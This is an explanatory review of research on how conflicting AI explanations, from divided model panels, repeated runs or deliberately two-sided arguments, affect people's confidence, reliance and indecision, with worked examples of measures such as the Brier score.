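# Indecision and low confidence when AI explanations conflict

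## What are conflicting AI explanations, and how can indecision be measured?

Conflicting AI explanations are two or more AI-generated justifications that support incompatible answers to the same question. People encounter them when they put one question to several chatbots, ask one chatbot twice, or ask it to argue both sides. Researchers study how these explanations affect readers' decision confidence, which is how likely a person thinks it is that their own answer is right, and indecision, which is the failure to settle on any answer. A person can lose confidence and still have an answer, and most experiments measure confidence much better than indecision.

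In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT some Wikipedia passages and the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft. They asked for two short paragraphs, one explaining why the claim is true and one explaining why it is false. The supporting paragraph cites Voyager 2's flyby in August 1989 and the planet's 14 known moons. The refuting paragraph cites the same facts, but wrongly counts proposals for future missions as visits and treats 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A careful reader will catch both errors, but both paragraphs sound confident and appeal to Wikipedia, so a reader in a hurry has little basis for choosing between them.

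### Where the conflict comes from

Two AI systems can be equally accurate and still disagree, because they can make their mistakes on different cases. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) built panels of such advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. Each adviser was a small prediction model that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right, though not always the same 35, and GPT-4o turned its reasons into a few plain sentences. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) point out in *Dissenting Explanations* that the share of cases on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, and reaches that limit only if the models never make the same mistake. Their two models, which sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, had error rates of 13% and 21%, so they could have disagreed on up to 34% of reviews, but they disagreed on 10%.

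A single model can also contradict itself from one run to the next, since language models choose their words partly by chance. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) adds that switching off this randomness does not fully solve the problem in AI agents, because an agent's surroundings change as it acts and the next run may take another path.

How often a model gives conflicting answers to the same question depends on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small models multiple-choice questions ten times each, and the models typically answered only 50% to 80% of them consistently. Larger models were much more consistent. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar test with 270 questions about computer security, which counted a question as consistently answered if the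 ten replies were more likely to support one another than not. By that fairly lenient standard, GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Claude 4.7 on 92.2% and Qwen 3 on 89.6%. Replies rated highly for quality can also conflict. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, one run of Claude 4.7 named two guarantees, encryption and validation of the domain, while another insisted on encryption only, and both replies got high marks.

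Rewording the question adds more variation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they frequently got a question right and then failed a paraphrase of it, even with randomness turned off. Such conflict carries some information about correctness. Across 8,000 runs of AI agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that consistent behaviour was associated with correct answers, though the agents also gave some wrong answers consistently.

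A two-sided explanation is different because the model is told to argue both sides. Si and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the word "true" or "false". The fact that ChatGPT produced a case against the Neptune claim is therefore no evidence against the claim, though the quality of the case could be. When a second model reaches the opposite verdict without being told to, the disagreement is itself a reason for doubt. People seem to respond to this difference. Reingold and colleagues showed one group a model's verdict along with the words in the review that counted for and against it. Another group saw the verdict with only its supporting words, then a second model's opposite verdict with the words supporting that. The first group followed the first model's wrong verdicts significantly more often.

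Explanations can also conflict when there is only one prediction. Many prediction models give no reasons, so data scientists use separate tools, such as LIME and SHAP, to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. These tools often give different estimates. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its name. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had often encountered it. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one tool but counted in the applicant's favor according to another.

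Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement between explanation tools by comparing their lists of the most important inputs. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that appear on both lists, and rank agreement is the share that appear in the same position on both. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. One tool ranks the top three inputs as income, debt and bankruptcy, and another ranks them as age, debt and income. Feature agreement is 2/3 because income and debt are on both lists. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only debt is in the same position.

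The model refuses the loan under either list, so the disagreement problem does not by itself leave a person between two verdicts. It creates doubt about the reasons for the refusal, which can spread to the refusal itself. The data scientist with the bankruptcy case would have trusted the refusal under one explanation but not the other. Reingold and colleagues make the same distinction between reasons and verdicts, counting one explanation as dissenting from another only if the two models predict different labels. The doubt about reasons is still real. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite tool, or gave no way of choosing.

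### The usual experiment

Most experiments on conflicting advice use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which participants answer, see advice, and answer again. In Tsuchiya and Baba's version, 348 crowdworkers each went through 50 cases. In one task, they read a short profile listing details such as age, education and weekly working hours, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They had to choose one of the two answers and rate their confidence from 0 to 6. Then they saw one or more AI predictions in turn, each with an explanation and a question to check that they had read it. Finally, they chose an answer and rated their confidence again.

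Researchers record a person's first answer because someone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI may have held it all along. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) discusses this confounder. The first answer lets researchers count how often people switched to the AI's answer, how often they did so when the AI was right, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

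People also change their minds without any advice. To account for this, the experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) included a control group whose members saw their own first answers again and could revise them without new information. Si and colleagues used a simpler design, asking for one answer per claim and comparing groups that had seen different material. This shows whether two-sided explanations change readers' average accuracy or confidence, but not whether any particular reader wavered.

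Researchers also have to specify whether they are measuring people's confidence in their own answers or in the AI's, because measuring only one can miss an effect on the other. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some forms of information about an AI's uncertainty lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, in one condition from an average of 4.25 to 3.96. Their confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly.

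### Reliance, calibration and the Brier score

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers express each as a rate. Participants in the hotel-review experiment judged 20 reviews, and the main model was wrong on 8 of them. A participant who followed its advice on 5 of those 8 would have an overreliance rate of 62.5%. A participant who rejected its advice on 3 of the 12 it got right would have an underreliance rate of 25%.

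These measures are hard to apply when two AIs give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. One of them must be right, so a person who picks the wrong answer has overrelied on one AI and underrelied on the other. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference point, and Tsuchiya and Baba chose the majority of the panel.

Neither rate takes account of how sure the person was. Calibration does: it is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. A common way to score confidence is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Take the stated probability that the answer is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all the judgments. Lower is better. Here are four invented judgments by one person:

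| Judgment | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 70% | right | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| C | 80% | wrong | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| D | 50% | right | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |

The average is 0.2475. Judgment D would also have scored 0.25 if it had been wrong, so a person who said 50% every time would average 0.25. These four judgments are barely better than having no opinion, because of C. If conflicting explanations had lowered confidence in C to 50%, the average would have improved to 0.15. If they had also lowered confidence in A and B to 50%, the average would have worsened to 0.25, because losing confidence improves the score on wrong answers but worsens it on right ones.

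The Brier score measures more than calibration. If half the claims in a set are true, a person who judges each one by tossing a coin and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which claims are true.

Many studies do not ask for probabilities. Si and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and converted the ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Participants who chose the lowest rating probably meant that they had no idea, which on a true-or-false question is a 50% chance of being right. Read as a probability, the converted score of 0 would instead mean they were certain that their answer was wrong. A low rating on such a scale is good evidence of low confidence, but it is hard to say where on the scale indecision begins.

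### What "undecided" can mean

A reader who feels torn after reading both paragraphs about Neptune could be in any of several states. In the table, "credence" means degree of belief.

| State | What is going on | What a true-or-false form records |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | The reader declines to give a verdict | Cannot record it |
| Postponing | The reader puts off the verdict to find out more | Cannot record it |
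| Credence near 50% | The reader thinks the claim about as likely true as false | Either answer |
| Guessing | The reader ticks "true" without thinking it likelier than "false" | "True" |
| Keeping the first answer with less confidence | The reader still believes "true", at 65% where it was 90% | "True" |

Credence near 50% is a state of belief, while abstaining, postponing and guessing are actions, and the two do not always go together. A doctor who is 80% sure that a mole is harmless may still postpone, because a mistake could be fatal. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a dermatologist described looking at the AI's opinion when unsure and "vacillating". The AI served as a second opinion on a decision that the doctor had not yet made and could postpone a little longer.

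A reader whose confidence drops from 90% to 65% is less sure but not undecided, because they still think their answer is the more likely one. The usual experiment detects this change most easily, so researchers may misreport lower confidence as an inability to decide.

### What a forced choice hides

In a forced choice, participants must pick an answer and cannot reply "undecided". A firm believer and a guesser then leave the same tick on the form. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) contains a striking case. A participant judged a medical case benign, with a confidence of 50. The AI also judged it benign, with 94. The participant then switched to cancer, with a confidence of 20. The verdicts alone would show a person overruling the AI to diagnose cancer, and the rating suggests a person with very little idea. (Taken literally, 20% confidence in cancer would make benign the better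 answer, which is another sign that people do not use these scales as probabilities.)

Confidence ratings are the best of the indirect signs. Researchers also look at response time, but a slow answer may come from wavering or from having two explanations to read, and in Si and colleagues' data response time had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.099). Switching answers is somewhat more informative. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) reports that more confident people were less likely to change their answer after a discussion with someone who disagreed. A switch is therefore a possible sign of earlier doubt, but it is weak evidence of doubt afterwards, because a good argument can move a person from one firm answer to another.

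Written comments describe the experience of indecision most directly. One of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me." But the participant wrote this in a questionnaire after all 50 cases, so nobody can match the confusion to a particular answer.

### Studies that let people decline to answer

A few experiments let participants decline to decide. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked people with legal or administrative training to check claims about confidentiality agreements with the help of one AI, and included an "I don't know" button. They reasoned that forcing a choice overstates overreliance, because someone who would normally leave a case undecided has to pick an answer, which may happen to match the AI's mistake. Participants rarely used the button, at a rate of 3.3% in one version of the task and lower in the others, down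 to zero. But the researchers had tried to keep the rate low by showing participants an invented record of past work, which sometimes included a superior's request to leave fewer cases undecided. Because the study used only one AI, participants also didn't have to weigh conflicting verdicts from different AIs.

At the other extreme, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people check factual claims and choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research". They used the prediction 54.6% of the time and chose research about 45% of the time. The second figure overstates how often people postponed a decision, because a follow-up question offered "The AI is incorrect" as a reason for choosing research, and a person who is sure that the AI is wrong has already decided. Confidence was around 5.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, but it referred to the choice between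 using the prediction and doing research, so a high rating could mean that someone was sure a claim needed more research.

Judges can also postpone a decision in some experiments on AI debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge decides when the debate ends.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct test. Judges had limited time with a story and chose between two answers to a question about it, using a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. Some judges' questions came with an argument for each answer, followed by a counter-argument to each. People wrote the arguments as stand-ins for an AI's.

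The researchers also varied the penalty for a mistake. At first the payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. For example, suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses three points. A judge with confidence p can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. With a penalty of 1.5 points, the threshold falls to 60%.

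Under the lower threshold, judges who read opposing arguments abstained about 7% of the time, and judges who read none abstained about 8% of the time. Under the higher threshold, the rates were 22% to 26% with arguments and 20% to 23% without. Raising the penalty for a mistake therefore roughly tripled abstention, while the opposing arguments made only a few points' difference, and not always in the same direction. The main experiment had only 16 judges, all chosen for doing well in a pilot, so a modest effect of the arguments could have gone undetected. The effect of the payments is harder to doubt, and it complicates comparisons of abstention rates between studies, because a judge who is 65% sure should answer under the lower threshold and abstain under the higher one.

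## What happens to confidence when several AI answers disagree?

People tend to become more confident when several AI systems agree and less confident when the systems split almost evenly. The most detailed evidence comes from Tsuchiya and Baba, who compared panels of one, three and five AI advisers. Those panel sizes are close to what people say they want, since 63% of users in *LLMartini* (2025) said that three to five models were enough to compare.

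A single AI that contradicts a person has a different effect. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a medical diagnosis, heard an AI voice confirm or contradict it, and then gave a final diagnosis. Confirmation raised their average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42 on a scale of 1 to 7, while contradiction barely changed it, from 4.42 to 4.34. Yet the odds of changing the diagnosis were about 230 times higher after a contradiction than after a confirmation. Many participants apparently switched to the AI's answer and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own. Switching to an AI's answer is harder when the AIs also contradict one another.

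### Confidence after unanimous and divided advice

Tsuchiya and Baba gave each participant one of three prediction tasks. One was the income task described earlier. In another, participants read a defendant's criminal record and other details and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read profiles and ratings from a speed-dating event and predicted whether someone would want to see their partner again. Participants were right on 64% of cases before they saw any advice, and each AI was right on 70%.

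The comparison of panel sizes uses data from 260 of the 348 participants. The other 88 saw panels of three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational tone. These human-like features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

On the whole, advice made people more confident. Among participants who consulted five AIs about income, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.10 on the scale of 0 to 6, and it also rose a little in most other groups. But these averages combine cases where the panel agreed and cases where it split, and confidence moved in opposite directions in the two. The table shows average confidence before and after advice. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

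| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3.90 → 4.41 | 3.66 → 4.06 | 3.86 → 4.26 |
| 2–1 | 3.47 → 3.26 | 3.69 → 3.46 | 3.58 → 3.36 |
| 5–0 | 4.16 → 4.59 | 3.57 → 3.91 | 3.81 → 4.30 |
| 4–1 | 3.65 → 3.87* | 3.61 → 3.62* | 3.50 → 3.65* |
| 3–2 | 3.79 → 3.17 | 3.54 → 3.13 | 3.35 → 3.21* |

Unanimous advice raised confidence by between a third and half of a point in every task. When the panel split almost evenly, such as three against two, confidence fell by 0.62 points on the income task and 0.41 on the reoffending task. It fell by only 0.14 on the dating task, which could easily be chance.

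Tsuchiya and Baba write that even a single dissenting AI can prompt greater caution, and that confidence "consistently declined" when the AIs diverged. Their figures support this for panels of three, where one dissenter is a third of the panel, but not for panels of five. When four AIs agreed and one dissented, confidence did not fall significantly in any of the three tasks, and average confidence rose slightly in all of them. The lone dissenter seems to have removed some or all of the boost a unanimous panel would have given, without making people less confident than they were at the start.

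The size of the majority therefore seems to matter more than whether anyone dissents. On the income task, the average change was +0.43 when all five AIs agreed, +0.22 when 80% of the panel agreed, −0.21 at 67% and −0.62 at 60%. The reoffending task showed the same order, but on the dating task the fall was slightly larger with a 2–1 split than with a 3–2 split. This comparison is rough because different people saw the panels of three and the panels of five.

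None of these averages amounts to indecision. Even the lowest, 3.13, is just above the middle of a scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident". But an average can hide a few people who were completely unsure, and there is a hint of this in the income task. The standard deviation of participants' confidence, a measure of spread, grew from 0.80 to 1.00 after a 3–2 split and shrank from 0.61 to 0.52 after a unanimous vote. A near-even split may have made some people much less confident while barely affecting others.

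### Are divided panels just a sign of harder cases?

In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the AIs' own predictions determined which cases they disagreed on. A case that divides the AIs may also be hard for people.

On the income task, participants' initial confidence averaged 4.16 on cases where the five AIs turned out to agree and 3.79 on cases where they turned out to split 3–2. Participants gave these ratings before seeing any advice, so the disagreement cannot have caused the gap. Their final ratings averaged 4.59 and 3.17, but the split cannot explain all of that difference because part of it was already there.

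The reoffending task is the cleanest test. Participants began almost equally confident on the two kinds of case, at 3.57 and 3.54, then gained 0.34 after a unanimous vote and lost 0.41 after a 3–2 split. Difficulty as participants first felt it can't explain that difference, but difficulty could still contribute in other ways. The AIs' explanations may be less convincing on hard cases, or people may grow less sure of a hard case when they look at it again. The experiment couldn't test the second possibility because it had no group that rated its confidence twice without advice.

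A newer experiment deals with the problem by assigning participants to different patterns of disagreement. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed a factual statement and a question of values in a group chat with three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. For one group, all three agents argued against the participant's view. For another, one agent opposed it and two supported it. A third group started with the same two-to-one split, but the two supporters changed sides, one in the third round and the other in the fourth. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at the start and throughout the four rounds.

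On the factual statements, by the second and third rounds, confidence had risen roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations more among people who faced united opposition than among people who faced one dissenter. By the end, the group whose agents had gradually converged had also gained much more confidence than the group with one dissenter, even though most of the panel agreed with the people in the latter group. The people who faced united opposition also changed their opinions fastest and furthest, so much of their new confidence was probably in a new answer.

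Because assignment was random, harder questions cannot explain these differences. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of disagreement, however, because the united panel opposed the participant while the divided panel mostly agreed with them. Both groups also gained confidence, so the difference is only in how much they gained. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

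In written comments, some participants said they went back and forth between accepting the agents' points and questioning how the discussion was being run. Lee and Lee call this pattern "oscillating", and it is the closest thing to indecision in their results. Some people became suspicious when agents changed sides without explaining why. These comments are good evidence that people wavered during the chat, but someone who wavered for four rounds could still have reached a verdict.

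### What people do with their first answer

The switching figures in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment show how often participants changed to the panel majority's answer when their own first answer had gone against it.

| Vote in panels of five | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

After a 3–2 split, people whose first answer matched the minority kept it 70% to 79% of the time. These figures exclude people whose first answer matched the majority, some of whom may have switched.

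People who are forced to choose may keep an answer without having made up their minds. Their lower confidence ratings could reflect either a weakened belief or a guess.

When the AIs disagreed with one another, participants kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. The differences were starkest in the income task. Participants whose first answer was right kept it 20% of the time when all five AIs were wrong, and 68% of the time when three of the five were. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 99% of the time when all five AIs gave it, and 31% of the time when three of the five did. In panels of three, a 2–1 split had the same two effects in all three tasks.

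After 2–1 and 4–1 splits, people's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones in every task, but after 3–2 splits they were not significantly more accurate in any task. People gave more accurate final answers with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% right against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%). With five AIs, they did not do significantly better than with one on any task, possibly because of the 3–2 splits.

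### Were people confused?

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that near-even splits led to "hesitation and confusion". Their evidence for this is thinner than their evidence about confidence.

After all 50 cases, participants answered the question "Did the AI support confuse you?" on a scale of 0 to 6. On the income task, the averages were 2.40 for people with one AI, 2.41 for people with three and 2.43 for people with five. Averages on the other two tasks ranged from 1.82 to 2.57, and the number of AIs made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. People with one AI never saw two AIs disagree, yet they reported about as much confusion as people with several.

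The written comments don't resolve this either. The participant who wrote that they were confused when the AIs disagreed had a panel of three, so they cannot have seen a 3–2 split.

A single question about the whole session is a crude way to measure confusion. Near-even splits made up only some of the 50 cases, and a person who was baffled by a few of them might still give the AIs a low score for confusion overall. The failure to find confusion therefore doesn't show that there was none. Hesitation is harder still to assess, because the researchers measured accuracy, reliance, confidence and questionnaire answers but not how long people took over each split.

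A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve confusion, fits the same results. Participants who see a 3–2 vote may decide that the panel is little help on this case and keep their first answer, with somewhat less confidence in it. They would then rarely switch, and would end up less confident and no more accurate. A 3–2 majority is also less likely to be right than a larger one, so people had less to gain by following it.

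### Conflicting answers from one model

Someone who asks a single model the same question several times may face a similar conflict. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, the participants read one, two or three passages presented as the work of an AI assistant called Infomigo. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which is correct, and others named Germany. ChatGPT wrote the original passages, and the researchers edited them so that the supporting details matched, such as by having each one credit the country's universities and research institutions. The arguments therefore gave readers little basis for choosing.

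Readers of conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity about 0.16 standard deviations lower than readers of consistent passages did, after the researchers controlled for other factors such as the share of passages that were correct. The effect is small and concerns people's confidence in the AI rather than in their own answers. Lee and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of their answers, but their main results are about comprehension, switching and the AI's perceived capacity.

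The participants' comments suggest that conflict affected their confidence in different ways. One person who had read two opposing passages asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?" Another found it "difficult to say for certain", although the reasoning seemed sound. A third, who had read three passages, chose the majority answer, which was wrong, and wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

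Many others seem to have followed the majority too. Among participants whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 out of 57 switched when the passages they read were consistent. When three passages split 2–1, 38 out of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Conflict cut switching from 95% to 70%, still far above the 28% to 44% that Tsuchiya and Baba found after 2–1 splits. The most likely reason is that people had less knowledge of their own to rely on. In a pilot, only about 20% of participants knew or could guess which country had the most laureates, whereas anyone can form some opinion about a person's income from their age, education and job.

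Indecision seems most likely when people read one passage on each side, but Lee and colleagues did not calculate a switching rate for that case because two opposing passages have no majority.

The researchers also report that conflict improved comprehension, but the advantage, about 0.13 standard deviations, appeared only once the statistical model allowed for other differences between the groups. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. When the researchers analysed the two formats separately, they found a significant benefit with two passages but not with three. They suggest that a third passage was too much to read closely.

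Part of the measured gain in comprehension was a better chance of choosing the right country. The first of the three test questions asked for the main answer, and participants who accurately repeated what a wrong passage had said got it wrong. The gain was largest on this question and absent on the third, which asked about a detail common to all the passages. However, some participants did describe reading more carefully. One wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information.

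*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with 19 people, nearly all of them students. Each participant saw GPT-4's responses to questions in three formats: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages marked in colour. The format made no significant difference to their trust in the model, how human it seemed to them or the effort they reported.

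The experiment had only 19 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and most participants did not see a sharp conflict. Each person considered one of four questions. The ten explanations of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn varied in focus but gave the same main answer, and one participant said that such consistency would make checking Google unnecessary. Only the five people given a logic puzzle saw answers that plainly contradicted one another. The puzzle asks which of three women has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, who cannot have an elder brother because she is the oldest child in her family.

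One participant who saw the puzzle decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, took the varied answers as a sign that the model knew a lot. If some people trust a model less when its answers differ and others trust it more, average trust may hardly change. Swoopes and colleagues had too few participants to tell whether this happened.

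### When a second opinion contradicts the AI

Many people will have only two opinions to compare. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied this case using verdicts without explanations. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdict of an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews. Three of the four groups also saw a verdict from another crowdworker. These second opinions agreed with the AI on about 77% of reviews for one group, about half for another, and 30% for the third.

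Second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, so accuracy did not change significantly. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion had about an 87% chance of giving the same verdict as the AI on a review that the AI had judged correctly. The chance was about 67% if a crowdworker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed on that review. On reviews that the AI had misjudged, the figures were 79% and 55%, so participants still sided with the AI more often than not, even when the second opinion disagreed with it.

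The group that saw the most disagreement got second opinions that were at best slightly better than a coin toss, and possibly much worse. These opinions matched the AI's on only 6 of 20 reviews, so at most 11 could be right: the 5 that the AI got wrong, plus the 6 on which they agreed.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model, although they were the same human verdicts under a new label. The label did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI, which suggests that the results may also apply when two AIs disagree.

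In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people whose second opinions rarely matched the AI were significantly more confident in their correct decisions than people who had no second opinion. Confidence in incorrect decisions did not differ reliably between any two groups. Tsuchiya and Baba, by contrast, found that confidence fell. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Tsuchiya and Baba tracked the same people before and after advice, while Lu and colleagues took a single rating per review and compared groups.

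Looking only at correct decisions also changes whose confidence is averaged. Suppose an unsure participant would have followed the AI to the right verdict but instead follows a mistaken second opinion. Their low rating drops out of the average, which rises although nobody has become more confident. Closer reading could also explain the rise, since participants whose second opinions often contradicted the AI spent longer on each review. They could settle the disagreement by checking the text of the review, but participants guessing a stranger's income could not check their answers this way.

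## What happens when an AI argues both for and against a claim?

When one AI argues both sides of a question, readers accept its mistakes less often, but they also miss more of the right answers it could have given them. The evidence for this trade-off in accuracy is fairly good. The evidence about confidence is weaker, and there is very little about indecision because most experiments made people choose an answer.

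Unlike a divided panel, an AI that argues both sides gives readers no majority to follow, so they have to judge the arguments on their merits or fall back on what they already believed.

### One explanation or two

The Neptune paragraphs come from an experiment in which Si and colleagues compared two-sided explanations with other kinds of help. Each of the 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims from FoolMeTwice, a collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others. Half of the claims in the test set were true. To keep the task hard, the researchers used only claims that drew on at least two Wikipedia sentences.

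The study had five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third a single explanation with ChatGPT's verdict, a fourth a two-sided explanation, and a fifth both the passages and a single explanation. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, wrote all the explanations from the same passages. Everyone had to answer "true" or "false".

The single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often each group answered correctly when the single explanation for a claim was right and when it was wrong.

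| What participants saw | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read one explanation mostly believed it. On claims that the explanation got wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that the single explanation got right. Both differences were statistically significant.

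ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the losses outweighed the gains. Weighting the two figures by that rate gives the two-sided group an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with 74% for people who read one explanation and 73% for people who read the passages. With a less accurate AI, the gains could outweigh the losses.

The 56% comes from about 70 judgments, too few to distinguish it from chance. A score near 50% could also mean either that most readers were guessing or that each side firmly persuaded about half of them. Only guessing would be indecision, but a forced choice records both the same way.

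The single explanation also came with a verdict, while the two-sided explanation left readers to work out which side ChatGPT would have favored. Some of the fall from 87% to 73% may therefore come from losing a verdict that was usually right, rather than from reading an opposing argument.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops a proposal for AI that presents competing hypotheses, with evidence for and against each, instead of a recommendation. Si and colleagues' results suggest that people would do worse with such a design whenever the omitted recommendation would have been right.

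Later work also shows the weakness of one-sided advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and label, while seeing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

### A convincing case for the wrong side

One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees, guided them to four World Series championships, and ranks third in major league history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The only mistake is the rank, which should be fifth.

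ChatGPT's refuting paragraph gives the correct rank. Its supporting paragraph repeats the claim's one false detail, that Torre ranks third, and attributes it to Wikipedia. It also adds the years Torre managed the Yankees, which makes the paragraph look well researched.

Careful reading is enough to solve the Neptune case but doesn't help much with Torre. The two paragraphs agree on the number of wins, cite the same encyclopedia and differ on a single number. The two-sided group had no passages to check, and the instructions discouraged them from searching the web. To a reader who doesn't follow baseball, "fifth" could just as easily have been the made-up number, and some participants chose the wrong side.

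An argument can be misleading even if none of its details are invented. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find flaws more easily in explanations that stay close to the evidence, but they warn that cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive. Telling an AI to defend a false claim would tend to encourage this kind of cherry-picking.

### How readers chose a side

Participants also explained each decision in their own words, and 41.8% of these rationales in the two-sided group compared the strength of the two arguments. One person wrote, "The refutation seems more logically sound." Another thought the supporting side was "trying too hard" to make the claim true. Comparing the arguments gave these readers a way to decide, which works as long as the true side tends to get the better argument.

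In another 26.9% of the rationales, readers noted that both sides supported the same answer. For example, one false claim stated that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000. Readers noticed that both paragraphs mentioned more than one sled, which refutes the claim, even though the supporting paragraph called it true. In several cases, ChatGPT called a claim true when asked to refute it.

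In more than a quarter of the rationales, the two explanations didn't really conflict. If the model always argued both sides competently, two-sided explanations would probably be harder to judge than they were in this experiment.

Si and colleagues don't break down the remaining 31% of rationales, which would include any guesses. For the group that read one explanation, they count guesses together with personal knowledge, and 46.4% of rationales cited one or the other when people gave a wrong answer despite a correct explanation. Si and colleagues give no such figure for the two-sided group, so it's unclear how many of its members chose an answer they didn't believe.

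Visible mistakes also helped readers of single explanations. When these readers rejected a wrong verdict, they pointed out in 40.7% of their rationales that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said a claim about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes was false, then said that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, just as the claim stated. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies than when they were consistent or absent.

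A model that argues both for and against a claim has more chances to contradict itself in ways readers can see. This may account for part of the benefit of two-sided explanations. If so, that part depends on the model arguing badly and would shrink as models got better at defending the wrong side.

### Did the conflict lower confidence?

People who read two-sided explanations were less confident in both their right and wrong answers than people who read the Wikipedia passages, with or without an explanation. But people who read a single explanation, and so saw no conflict, were also less confident than the passage readers. Conflict therefore can't fully explain the two-sided group's lower confidence, and it may not contribute at all.

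Access to the passages could explain the difference. People who have read the source have more to base an answer on than people who have read only a model's account of it. People with passages also took longer, about two and a half minutes per claim compared with one minute for a single explanation. That extra effort may have made them surer of their answers.

Comparing people who read one explanation with people who read two would isolate the effect of conflict. Si and colleagues plot the confidence of both groups but don't report a test of the difference. With 16 people in each group, such a test would probably have detected only a large effect.

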